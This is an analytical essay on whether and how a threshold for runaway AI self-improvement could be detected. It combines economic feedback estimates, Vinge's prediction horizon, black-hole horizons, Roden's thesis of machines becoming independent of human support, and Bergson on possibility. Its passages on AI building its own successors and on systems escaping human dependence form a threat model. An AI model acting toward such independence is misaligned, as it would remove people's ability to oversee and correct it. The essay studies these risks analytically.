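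A bottleneck may also appear after acceleration has begun. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power needed for that process to zero, training still requires half the original amount. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of episode a "growth spurt". The feedback condition holds for a while and progress speeds up, but the feedback weakens once the other process accounts for most of the computing power used.

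For this reason they distinguish a self-sustaining acceleration from a finite-time singularity in AI capability, which they call an intelligence explosion, using the term more narrowly than Good did. In a self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. This can happen without a singularity. In these models, Good's machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion if ideas became harder to find or an essential input ran short.

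Money works in the opposite direction, because more capable AI earns revenue that pays for the computers and data needed to improve it further. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, growth accelerates if the contributions of the software loop and these economic loops add up to more than 1. If the software loop contributed 0.7 and the economic loops 0.4, they would pass the threshold together, though neither would alone. An estimate that puts the software loop below 1 therefore does not rule out a singularity. The economic loops are slower, though, because people have to build factories and power stations.

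### Estimates of the feedback parameter

Most of economists' evidence comes from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied how much technical progress the United States gets for its research effort. Epoch AI cites their estimate of $r$ for the whole economy as about 0.32, and got about 0.25 when it repeated the analysis. At 0.32, doubling the number of researchers raises the level of technology by only about 25%, and doubling the level of technology takes almost nine times as many researchers. At 0.25, it takes sixteen times as many. Cunningham and colleagues describe steady growth in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, that takes ever more research effort to maintain.

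These figures show that steady exponential progress is compatible with a value of $r$ far below 1, as long as the number of researchers keeps rising. They do not show that AI research would fizzle, because progress in the wider economy depends on field trials, factories and other things that may slow research in ways that do not apply to software.

The best software data come from Stockfish, a chess program. Its developers test every proposed change by playing versions of the program against each other, and they record how much each accepted change improves its play. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of tests and converted each improvement into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It estimated $r$ at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold is a little more than one standard error above this estimate, so the data favour a fizzle but do not rule out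 an explosion.

Epoch AI also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The median estimate of $r$ was above 1 in all four, but not by a statistically significant margin. Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress for each field, and it measured effort by counting the people who published relevant papers. The vision and reinforcement learning estimates also measure how efficiently a system learns, whereas the growth equation requires a measure of how efficiently it runs. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result.

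For AI itself, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency roughly triples each year, meaning that a given level of performance needs a third of the computing power it needed a year earlier. They estimate that research effort also roughly triples. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives a return of 1, which would be exactly on the threshold if AI did all the research and experiments were not a constraint. The exact match is probably an accident of round numbers. The efficiency figure comes from a 2024 paper, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how they divide their research budgets.

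### Claims that the threshold is behind us

AI systems do not yet do all AI research, so the current feedback also depends on how much they help. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product of three terms:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{gain in research effort from better AI} \times \text{gain in AI from better software} > 1$$

They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The first term is 1, as above. The third is about 6.5, so a 1% improvement in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the score. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by more than about $1/6.5$, or 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so on these assumptions Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research more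 than about 15% more productive.

The estimate of the actual gain covers the sixteen points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that it made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over sixteen points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a twelvefold gain over the same period.

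Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it comes from people judging their own work. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would come to roughly 2% to 4% per point by the same calculation. The gain in total research effort is also usually smaller than the gain on the tasks people use AI for, because human labour is only one part of research.

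On this evidence, AI research had not begun a self-sustaining acceleration by September 2026. The continuous exponential that Altman called a singularity in July does not show that anyone has crossed the threshold. Companies were rapidly adding researchers and computers, and feedback below the threshold amplifies the growth of these inputs just as a subcritical pile amplifies its natural neutrons. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, if the product of the three terms, $G$, is constant and below 1, the loop eventually multiplies the effect of outside growth by $1/(1-G)$. Their figures give a $G$ of about 0.56, which would more than double the rate of progress. Altman could therefore be right that AI is speeding up its own development but wrong to call this a singularity, if the word means runaway growth.

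One way the conclusion could be wrong is that the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. Suppose engineers were only 1.5 times as productive when the score was six points below Opus 4.8's, and the rest of the fourfold gain came over those six points. The average would be the same, but the recent gain would be about 16% per point, just over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

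The estimate of the threshold may also be wrong. A more recent estimate, by Ho, is that software efficiency is rising tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1, the required gain falls to about 7% per point, and 9% is enough. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for the largest models, about 2.5-fold a year, raises the requirement to about 18%. Faster growth in research effort would raise it too, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. Concluding that the threshold has been crossed requires combining one of the highest estimates of software progress with a survey result that is probably exaggerated. A crossing is therefore unlikely on present evidence, but the margin is small compared with the disagreement over the inputs.

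Other measurements show AI contributing more to research but don't establish how close the threshold is. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic report that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also compared Claude models' decisions with those of human researchers. The models released in 2025 made the better decision about half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. But more code does not necessarily produce more discoveries, and a better decision about an experiment may save an afternoon or several months.

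Forecasters have generally treated a crossing as possible but not certain. In August 2025, METR asked experts and people with strong forecasting records whether the growth rate of effective compute, which combines software efficiency with computing power, would triple by 2029. The experts' median probability was 20%, and the forecasters' was 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. His prediction is about full automation, which leads to acceleration only if the feedback is strong enough.

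Even if the technical condition holds, people may prevent the crossing. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI could become able to do research as well and as cheaply as people while regulation or slow adoption kept people in the jobs. They also note that local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress depends on a growing supply of computing power, such decisions affect whether the feedback becomes strong enough.

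### Recognising a crossing while it happens

Fermi had favourable conditions for finding his threshold. He knew what to count, he could add one layer and wait until morning, and he could take out the cadmium, measure, and put it back. AI companies change their models, staff, data and computers all at once, and nobody holds the rest fixed to see what a better model adds.

Even with a pile, it is hard to tell at first whether it is just below or just above the threshold. Suppose that one natural neutron appears in every generation. After 100 generations, a pile with $k = 0.999$ contains about 95 neutrons and a pile with $k = 1.001$ about 105. After 5,000 generations, the first has levelled off at just under 1,000, while the second has about 147,000 and is still growing. Fermi noticed that the intensity took a long time to settle just below the critical point and a long time to rise just above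 it.

Software should behave similarly. In the worked example, efficiency after one year was 3.1 with $r$ above 1 and 2.5 with $r$ below 1, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide. If companies are also buying more computers, progress can accelerate for a time on either side of the threshold. A graph of AI capability would therefore show a crossing only after some delay, and observers might mistake a temporary acceleration for a crossing.

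A better method is to measure the strength of the feedback directly, as Fermi did. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also propose experiments that give some teams a more capable model than others, or vary teams' labour and computing power. A cheaper option is for companies to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computers, or both. There are no public figures for how much companies spend on running AI systems to do research.

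Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort. This is valid only while efficiency improves at a roughly constant rate. Crossing the threshold would end that steady improvement, so the estimate would be least reliable when it matters most. The other two terms in their method do not depend on a constant rate in the same way. They list measuring the return under changing growth as future work.

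The acceleration might also be confined to work that computers can check automatically, such as making code run faster or solving mathematical problems. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all useful abilities. Economic statistics might then show little change while AI research was already speeding itself up. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

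None of these difficulties makes the threshold impossible to find in advance. Economists can state the condition, and companies could collect much of the evidence needed to test it. If companies crossed the threshold without noticing, they would be surprised, like the researchers Vinge describes.

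## Vinge's event horizon and Roden's disconnection

Even a perfect measurement of the feedback in AI research would not show what self-improving machines would do. Vinge called the arrival of superhuman intelligence a singularity because of this unpredictability. His 1993 essay describes it as the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Vinge drew some of his evidence from his own trade, hard science fiction, whose writers try to work out in detail where technology may lead. He reported that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it soon, and even a civilisation spread over a few planets seemed to belong to minds beyond ours. This is good evidence that such stories are hard to write, but a forecaster may need to know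 much less than a novelist, who has to know how a character thinks and talks.

The wall mainly concerns minds that differ from ours in more than speed. Vinge called a machine "weakly superhuman" if it thinks as a person does, only faster, and people have some idea of what a person could do with a thousand extra years. To suggest how different "strong superhumanity" might be, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of thinking, would ever produce a human insight.

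### The 1998 exchange

In 1998 Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea from more than a dozen writers and researchers, and Vinge replied to them. In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

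He also explained that he had wanted the metaphor to convey, in part, a "wall" or "prediction horizon". He had borrowed "singularity" from general relativity, where he took it to mean a place at which a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite, so his singularity differs from the ones in the equations for population and software.

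Hanson rejected the idea that minds fall on a single scale, with each unable to understand those far above it. Goldfish cannot understand people because they lack the capacity for abstract thought. People have that capacity, and their sciences of language, computation and the brain apply to minds in general. He therefore expected people to understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own. He thought uncertainty would increase gradually the further ahead people looked, as in any forecast, rather than at a sharp horizon.

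In the discussion on the Extropians' mailing list, the programmer Hal Finney considered the popular comparison between people facing posthumans and insects facing people. He pointed out that insects deal with people rather well at the level of detail they can manage. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, while lice and cockroaches thrive in human company. People might likewise predict some simple things about superhuman minds without following their thoughts. That seems right, but the simple things may not be the ones that matter, just as avoiding large animals does not protect a butterfly from insecticide.

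The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that the original claim was strong because it meant nobody could gain the knowledge, however hard they tried. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to steer towards a good singularity, because they could not anticipate the results of their actions.

Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and that a more level-headed view had come to seem more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. On that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but have extraordinarily good intuition, supplied by processes it was not conscious of. His instinct still favoured the strong claim, but he liked to speculate about superhumans, and thought that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" if the change came slowly.

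"Less understandable" is a matter of degree, so it does not mark a line. People might foresee how a superhuman mind would trade with its rivals but not what mathematics it would discover. Another contributor, Alexander Chislenko, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon implies an observer, and he thought that for most people it had already arrived. If a singularity is a prediction horizon, humanity has no single threshold to cross. The creation of a superhuman mind, by contrast, would be one event for everybody. Bostrom asked whether, if such a mind appeared and people could still predict it, there would have been no singularity or one that Vinge had misdescribed. He called the question purely verbal, but the answer changes what it means to claim that a singularity exists only when crossed.

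Vinge also thought people could see the wall coming. He named signs to watch for, such as lasting technological unemployment and a move from deterministic software engineering to unpredictable, "biological" methods. Modern neural networks, which people train instead of programming line by line, fit the second sign fairly well. He also described a future without a singularity, in which large systems would keep failing. By 2050, analysts might be explaining that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each tenfold improvement in computers adds the same fixed amount. He now called the singularity one of the more likely scenarios, but the alternative he took most seriously was still that engineers would be unable to produce one, rather than that they would decide against it.

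### A horizon that depends on the future

The popular name for Vinge's wall, "event horizon", does not occur in the 1993 essay. A black hole's event horizon is the boundary between places from which light can eventually escape to any distance and places from which it never can. Because "never" covers the whole future, where the horizon is now depends on what happens later. Nielsen (2008), in *Black holes and black hole thermodynamics without event horizons*, calls this feature "teleological", a word physicists use here without implying any purpose.

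A thought experiment by Sorkin and Sudarsky, in *Large Fluctuations in the Horizon Area and what they can tell us*, makes the effect easy to calculate. Light is trapped between two thin spherical mirrors, forming a hollow shell. When the inner mirror becomes transparent, the light falls towards the centre. The space inside the shell is empty, and nobody there would feel any gravity from the shell.

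Let the shell have the mass of the Sun. A black hole forms if that mass shrinks within its Schwarzschild radius,

$$r_s = \frac{2GM}{c^2} \approx 3 \text{ km}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the mass and $c$ the speed of light. Now suppose that somebody at the centre sends out a flash of light when the shell's radius is $R$. The flash moves outwards and the shell moves inwards, both at the speed of light, so they meet at $R/2$. The flash escapes only if the shell is still larger than $r_s$ when they meet, which requires $R$ to be more than $2r_s$, or 6 km. Any flash that leaves the centre later is too late. The horizon therefore starts at the centre when the shell is still 6 km in radius, and it expands at the speed of light until it meets the shell at 3 km.

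| Time before the shell reaches 3 km (microseconds) | Radius of shell (km) | Radius of horizon (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | none |
| 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 |

For about ten microseconds, a horizon grows through empty space that no matter has yet reached. But if another mirror had turned the light back when the shell was at 4.5 km, every flash from the centre would have escaped, and there would never have been a horizon, even at the moments for which the table lists a radius.

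In one of Sorkin and Sudarsky's examples, the shell sits still at one and a half times the Schwarzschild radius, about 4.4 km for the Sun's mass, until a quantum device determines at random whether the light is released. If the light is released, the horizon started about five microseconds before the random outcome and had already reached a radius of 1.5 km when the outcome occurred. If the light is not released, there was no horizon. Sorkin and Sudarsky stress that, with only the information available before the outcome, it is "objectively impossible for anyone to find out" whether there is a horizon.

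In *Physical observability of horizons*, Visser (2014) shows that longer experiments would not help. He considers a laboratory surrounded by a shell whose Schwarzschild radius is larger than the laboratory's radius plus the distance light travels during the experiment. If the shell crosses its Schwarzschild radius just as the experiment ends, the whole laboratory was inside an event horizon throughout, but its instruments recorded ordinary empty space. For an hour-long experiment, the shell would need the mass of about 370 million Suns. Nielsen remarks that if a large enough shell were collapsing around us, an event horizon could be passing through us now.

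An event horizon is the closest thing in physics to a boundary that exists only if something happens later. It fits the hindsight reading, on which people can locate a threshold only afterwards, because physicists can calculate where the horizon was once they know the collapse went ahead. But Vinge did not extend the metaphor this way, and the extension does not support the claim that a singularity exists only when crossed.

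The horizon depends on later events, and nobody has to cross it. An observer at the centre of the shell ends up inside without moving. In *Isolated and dynamical horizons and their applications*, Ashtekar and Krishnan (2004) describe a star that collapses into a black hole, followed a million years later by another shell of matter. Because of the second shell, the event horizon was always slightly outside the surface that had looked like it for those million years. According to Booth's *Black hole boundaries* (2005), locating an event horizon means waiting until "the end of time".

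Physicists also know the condition for collapse in advance. An engineer in charge of the shell could calculate the 3 km limit and turn the light back before it got there. The engineer could not know whether a horizon had already begun, but only because they would not know whether the collapse would continue.

An event horizon does not block prediction either. People outside a black hole cannot see what happens inside it, but they can use general relativity to predict much of it, as Visser does when he follows the collapsing shell down to the centre. By contrast, people could not predict the aftermath of a technological singularity, but any survivors could watch it. Vinge's wall is more like the horizon of a rocket that accelerates for ever, which Nielsen mentions in passing. Light sent from far enough behind the rocket will never reach its pilot. Other travellers do not share this horizon,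 and it disappears if the pilot turns off the engine, just as a forecaster's horizon might recede if the forecaster became cleverer.

Visser and Nielsen prefer to define black holes by the trapping horizon instead of the event horizon. At a trapping horizon, gravity is strong enough that even outgoing light no longer spreads out. A laboratory of finite size can detect one. In Visser's symmetrical example, researchers would measure how strongly gravity stretches and squeezes objects and how much vertical lines converge, then calculate whether the laboratory was inside. The two horizons coincide in a black hole that never changes. Visser sees little evidence that event horizons survive once quantum effects are included, so there may be none in nature.

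Definitions of the singularity differ in the same way. The Extropians' moment of fastest progress is like an event horizon, because it depends on everything that happens afterwards. The feedback parameter for AI research is more like a trapping horizon, because people can estimate it from present conditions. A singularity seems impossible to find in advance partly because people choose a definition that refers to the future.

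### Roden's disconnection thesis

The philosopher David Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, offers a definition that mentions neither superhuman intelligence nor the limits of prediction. He starts with the claim, weaker than Vinge's, that descendants of present-day humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. This need not involve self-improving machines, or improvement of any kind. Suppose that people came to share their thoughts directly in some rich, non-linguistic form, and gradually lost language. They might no longer have beliefs that a sentence can express. They would have gained one capacity and lost another, and calling them "enhanced" would miss much of the change.

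To explain what such beings would have left behind, Roden distinguishes narrow humans from the Wide Human. Narrow humans are members of the species *Homo sapiens*. The Wide Human is the worldwide system they form together with their languages, laws, cities, machines and domestic animals. Anything that depends on this system to keep functioning and contributes something to it is widely human, including mobile phones and toothbrushes. People depend on the system too. Hardly anyone could do long division without learning a method and a way of writing numbers that other people invented.

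He also widens the concept of descent. A wide human descendant is anything that a part of the Wide Human produces by a technical process, and anything that such a descendant produces in turn. By this definition, an AI system is our descendant, just as a genetically altered child is.

Roden defines a wide human descendant as posthuman if and only if it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human through technical alteration, or is a wide descendant of something that has. To cease to belong, it must become "feral", Roden's word for being able to function and reproduce outside the human system.

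Intelligence is not enough to pass this test. A machine that outperformed every scientist would still be widely human if people had to build, repair and power it. Roden made this point about the AI of his day, and it holds for the AI of 2026. A much less intelligent machine that could mine its own materials and copy itself might pass, although Roden thinks beings with less than human abilities are unlikely to do so. An intelligence explosion and a disconnection could therefore each happen without the other.

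### Why Roden does without a human essence

A more familiar approach would define a posthuman as anything that has lost a property no human can lack, such as the capacity for moral choice. Posthumans would then be easier to judge in advance, because people could ask how bad each loss would be. Roden compares this approach to negative theology, which describes God only by what God is not.

Roden rejects essentialism because essences seem to explain nothing in science. Species arise through natural selection among differing individuals, and according to the biologist Ernst Mayr, two species stay separate because they do not interbreed. The bioethicist Nicholas Agar applies this account to posthumans, arguing that people would become posthuman when enhancement stopped them from breeding with everyone else. Roden keeps the idea of a population that splits off but finds interbreeding too narrow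 a test, since laboratories can move genes between species and machines do not breed.

Roden's definition does not depend on this argument. He says it is compatible with a human essence and merely makes one unnecessary. The argument matters more for Vinge's wall, because if people have no fixed cognitive essence, there is no fixed set of things they can never understand. The technology that produced posthumans might also produce go-betweens who could think in both human and posthuman ways.

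In an earlier abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden considers an objection based on the work of the philosopher Donald Davidson, who doubted that anyone could make sense of a way of thinking wholly alien to ours. Roden replies that the objection shows at most that somebody, not necessarily us, could in principle interpret posthumans.

### The argument that disconnections are unpredictable

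Roden's argument can be set out in six steps.

1. Many different technologies might cause a disconnection, and they may have little else in common.
2. The only sure way to show that a technology is feasible is to build a working model.
3. So until somebody builds one, nobody has reliable grounds for saying which imagined technologies could really cause a disconnection.
4. Once somebody has built one, the power to cause a disconnection exists, and the process may be about to begin.
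5. A disconnection is probably "diachronically emergent", meaning that it results from a process over time and that nobody can infer it from the starting conditions. They have to let the process run.
6. So nobody can predict the morally important features of a disconnection before it happens.

In the paper's abstract, Roden argues that a computer simulation could not safely anticipate a disconnection, because any simulation good enough to anticipate one would be powerful enough to set off a singularity itself.

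The second step requires more than engineers usually need. Fermi's team identified the layer at which Chicago Pile-1 would become critical while the pile was still too small to sustain a reaction. Roden could count that smaller pile as a partial prototype, but then building something relevantly like a disconnection can be much safer than producing one.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step, which Roden claims only is plausible. Even if it is true, it does not rule out every forecast. Meteorologists have to run a simulation to predict a storm, but they can do so without producing the storm. Roden's reply about simulations is stronger for minds than for storms, because a sufficiently detailed simulation of a posthuman's thinking would itself be doing that thinking. A cruder model would not, but it might still be enough to predict whether a group of machines could keep itself supplied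 with electricity and spare parts.

### Finding the boundary without knowing what lies beyond it

Roden defines disconnection as independence from the human system, whatever posthumans think or value. We could therefore know where the boundary is without knowing what posthumans would be like. A gamekeeper can establish that escaped mink are breeding along a river without any idea of what it is like to be a mink. Similarly, engineers could list what a system still needs from people, such as fuel, repairs and new parts, and watch the list get shorter.

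The abstract used "disconnection thesis" differently, for the possibility that people might be unable to understand or evaluate posthuman lives. That definition made ignorance of what posthumans are like part of disconnection. By 2013 Roden was defining disconnection in terms of independence instead, so the argument about unpredictability applies to it less directly.

If many technologies could lead to a disconnection, observers may still be watching the wrong one. A system could also be able to survive without people but never do so. The only way to know for certain would be to leave it without human support, and if it survived, the test would be hard to tell from a disconnection. Shorter tests, such as cutting off its supply of parts for a month, would give some evidence at less risk.

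Roden also allows that a disconnection may happen gradually, over more than a human lifetime, and may remain partial. *The King of Weird Futures*, a blog review of his work, suggests that he proposed the thesis largely to find a clear boundary in a continuum of people and technology. If so, he has only partly succeeded. A colony of machines that needed one shipment of parts from Earth every fifty years would be almost independent, and his definition does not settle whether it had disconnected. A blurred boundary can still be visible, though, just as people can see a coastline even when the tide makes its exact position uncertain.

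The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Posthuman Life*, the book in which Roden developed these ideas, is gloomier. On its account, people may not realise that they are crossing the bridge until they look back from the other side, and they will most likely identify the dangerous technologies too late. Roden's paper does not fully support this hindsight reading. He writes that the evidence about a technology will not be available until technical change is "poised for disconnection", which is still before disconnection happens. People could therefore have a warning, though it may be very short, but they could not know beforehand whether the result would be good.

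All of this concerns what people can know. A disconnection may have been possible all along even if nobody can show that it is feasible before a prototype exists. The idea that events become possible only by happening, which the philosophers Henri Bergson and Jean-Pierre Dupuy explored, would need a separate argument.

Roden treats a disconnection as contingent, since he accepts that technology on this planet might never lead to one. It is less clear that anyone could choose whether it happens. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks technology augments itself, as techniques in one field multiply the effects of techniques in others, so nobody can foresee where it is going. A disconnection might then depend on many small accidents rather than on any decision that anyone recognised as important.

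### Making posthumans in order to judge them

The ethical problem begins with what Roden calls the posthuman impasse. If our technology might produce posthumans, we seem to have a duty to consider whether that would be good. But if they would be very unlike us, we may be unable to do so. In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, software agents trade too fast for any conscious person to follow, and break up inhabited planets to put the material to more "productive" use. Stross can decide that this outcome is bad, but people who met real posthumans might not be able to tell whether the outcome was good or bad.

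Roden's solution is to help create posthumans, because people will be in a better position to evaluate them once some exist. So if we have an interest in evaluating posthumans, we have an interest in making them or in becoming posthuman ourselves. In his abstract, Roden says that anything less than a commitment to engineering posthumans amounts to an uninformed rejection of their value. He also prefers becoming posthuman to watching others do it, because those who change might be able to shape what they become.

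Roden considers the objection that a disconnection could go terribly wrong and that people should take precautions against it. The strictest form of the precautionary principle forbids any technology whose long-term effects are uncertain. Roden replies that this would forbid almost every decision about technology, including the decision to give one up. A more reasonable version requires some evidence of harm before anyone intervenes, but he thinks this evidence will not exist until a disconnection is close, so people have to get near one to recognise the danger. He compares present-day forecasters with those of the nineteenth century, who could not have guessed that abstract work on logic by George Boole and Gottlob Frege would lead to programming languages.

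This reply justifies less than Roden wants. If the evidence appears when a disconnection is close, a cautious person has a reason to go that far and stop, but no reason to go through with it. We also have an interest in evaluating posthumans only if there are any, because if nobody makes them, we have not misjudged anyone.

Roden also claims in his abstract that precaution makes sense only when people know the worst case, and that they cannot know it here. But in his 2013 paper, he says that some posthuman futures could lead to the rapid extinction of all humans, "or something even worse". That outcome is bad enough to plan for, even if nobody can say how likely it is. The abstract also calls for "an affirmative ethic of radical self-alteration", while the paper concludes only that seeking to create posthumans is compatible with a reasonable degree of caution.

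Even a successful disconnection might not settle the question of value. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Roden moves too quickly from agency to moral agency. Roden suggests that posthumans might be better than people at reflecting on their principles, and so more moral, but the reviewer points out that morality also involves motives and emotions. A being could reason about ethics better than any human and still not care what happens to us. People who made such a being to evaluate it would learn this, but might by then be unable to act on it.

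## Bergson and Dupuy on events that become possible by happening

Roden doubted that anyone could show in advance that a disconnection was feasible, but he accepted that it might have been feasible all along. The French philosopher Henri Bergson went much further in "The Possible and the Real", arguing that a new thing is not possible before it exists, and that people believe otherwise because they project its possibility into the past afterwards. He wrote the essay for a Swedish review, based on a talk he gave at Oxford in 1920.

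If Bergson is right, the creation reading, which holds that a threshold is not even possible until someone crosses it, may have some merit. But his examples came mostly from art and living things.

### Tomorrow's play

During the First World War, an interviewer asked Bergson how he pictured the great play of tomorrow. Bergson answered that if he knew what it would be, he would write it. The interviewer seemed to think that the play already existed as a possibility, and that a philosopher might be able to find it. Bergson told him that the play was not yet possible. The interviewer replied that it must be, since somebody was going to write it. Bergson granted only that, once written, it *will have been* possible.

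Suppose someone writes a play in 1925. On Bergson's view, people can truly say from then on that the play was possible in 1915, but nobody could have truly said so in 1915, and it would never have become true if the play had not been written. He denied that this lets the future change past events. Only the possibility is placed in the past. It consists of the real thing plus an act of mind that projects its image backwards, much as a reflection needs a mirror and appears only when someone steps in front of it.

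Bergson thought it was a mistake to see a possible thing as a real thing that still lacks existence, as most people do. He thought the question of why there is something instead of nothing rests on a similar mistake. He argued that "nothing" is a word for the absence of what somebody was looking for, so the idea of nothing contains more than the idea of something.

According to Sinclair's *Bergson on Possibility and Novelty* (2014), Bergson's main target was Leibniz, who held that God surveys all possible worlds and makes the best one real. On that view, history follows a programme and nothing new ever happens. Bergson thought that defenders of free will made the same error when they described freedom as a choice between ready-made possibilities.

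He also thought that explanations after the event strengthen the illusion. Historians can always find earlier events that account for what happened. But they could have accounted for a quite different outcome just as well, by choosing other earlier events or describing the same ones differently.

### Two meanings of "possible"

Bergson accepted that *Hamlet* was possible before Shakespeare wrote it, but only in the sense that no insurmountable obstacle stood in the way, which he considered a truism. He objected that people go from "nothing prevents it" to "it already exists as an idea". When the gate at a level crossing is shut, you know that nobody will cross the line, but not who will cross when it opens. Anyone who had the whole of *Hamlet* in mind as a possibility would have had to think, feel and perceive everything that Shakespeare did. That person would have been Shakespeare, and the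 play would already have existed.

Schulthess, in *Bergson, truth-making, and the retrograde movement of the true*, traces the argument to a view about judgements. For Bergson, saying that an event was possible beforehand amounts to saying that it was already true that it would happen. But a judgement needs terms, and the terms for something radically new do not exist until the thing does. In 1500, nobody could judge, truly or falsely, that someone would write *Hamlet*, because the name did not yet refer to anything. This reasoning does not apply to events that repeat. Astronomers can make true judgements about the next eclipse because there have been eclipses before.

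Bergson made a matching exception for closed systems that obey mathematical laws, whose future states people can calculate. Chicago Pile-1 was nearly such a system, so Fermi's success in locating the critical layer does not refute Bergson.

People can also represent the threshold condition for an intelligence explosion in advance, since economists have already written it as $r > 1$. The machines' behavior afterwards might be as unforeseeable as *Hamlet*. Bergson's argument would then apply to what follows the crossing, while the threshold itself could exist beforehand. That is much closer to Vinge's claim about prediction than to the creation reading.

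In a footnote, Bergson went further and suggested that in certain cases we should ask whether obstacles became surmountable only through the creative act that surmounted them. On this view, the obstacles were insurmountable before the act and would have stayed so without it. This is the closest he came to the creation reading, but he gave no example.

Climbers might be unable to scale a cliff until one of them invents a new way of using a rope. But the rock, the rope and the human body already allowed the new method, or it would have failed. The cliff was insurmountable given what people knew how to do, but not given what they could have learned to do. The footnote seems to conflate these two senses of "insurmountable".

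### Possibility without foresight

Sinclair argues that Bergson's case assumes that something is possible only if somebody could conceive of it. Even if nobody can foresee the statue that a sculptor will make from a block of marble, the stone's properties and the sculptor's abilities make it possible. The idea of the statue arrives late because of what people know. This is Aristotle's notion of possibility as potentiality, and it suits thresholds well. A reservoir's potential to flood a valley depends on the water and the height of the dam, whether or not anyone has imagined the flood.

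Bergson's admirers have tried to supply what is missing. Vladimir Jankélévitch, writing in 1931, attributed to him an unstated idea of "organic possibility", which differs from the mere absence of obstacles as a promise differs from permission. Gilles Deleuze distinguished the possible from the "virtual", which has no finished form and can become actual only through invention. Sinclair objects that Bergson himself used the two words as synonyms. Neither proposal helps the creation reading, because both restore to the past something from which the event can develop.

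The claim that possibility travels backwards also has problems. Bergson's best example comes from literature. He said that classical writers had no romantic side until the Romantics created it in them. Sinclair replies that once readers notice this romantic side, it is an actual feature of the old books and no longer a mere possibility. Bergson also wrote of "isolating" this feature and cutting it out, which suggests that it was already there. Sinclair concludes that Bergson merely asserts that the present puts possibilities into the past.

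Sinclair also objects that Bergson conceded that not just any new reality can emerge at a given point in history, but never explained what about the past admits some futures and excludes others. Without an explanation, "nothing is possible before it happens" is hard to tell apart from "anything might happen". This objection matters more for thresholds, because someone who wants to avoid a particular outcome needs to know which futures the present admits.

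### Disasters that nobody believed in

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French engineer and social philosopher, extended the argument from art to disaster. In his 2005 conference paper *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, he argues that people often know a catastrophe is coming and still do not believe it, and that uncertainty is not what stops them from preventing it.

Dupuy quotes Bergson's memories of August 1914. Before war was declared, it had seemed to Bergson "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible". When it came, he felt a kind of admiration for how easily it had passed from the abstract to the concrete. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Dupuy heard people say that the worst horror had now *become* possible. He thinks Bergson's account of art fits the attacks better than the commonsense view that whatever happens must already have been possible. In Dupuy's view, the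 terrorists created the possible at the same time as the real.

Simmons (2016), in *Reasoning the Disaster*, describes the result as an encounter that people always miss. The disaster seems impossible before it happens and normal afterwards. Simmons presents Bergson's passage about possibility going back into the past as a comment on the outbreak of war, but in Bergson's essay the passage is about the play.

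The argument is weaker for a war than for a work of art. Nobody could have had *Hamlet* in mind in 1500, whereas many people had a European war in mind in 1913, and general staffs had drawn up railway timetables for it. Bergson himself had thought the war probable, which required some idea of what it would be. By his own test, then, a war was possible in advance, at least in outline, and he lacked only the belief that it would happen.

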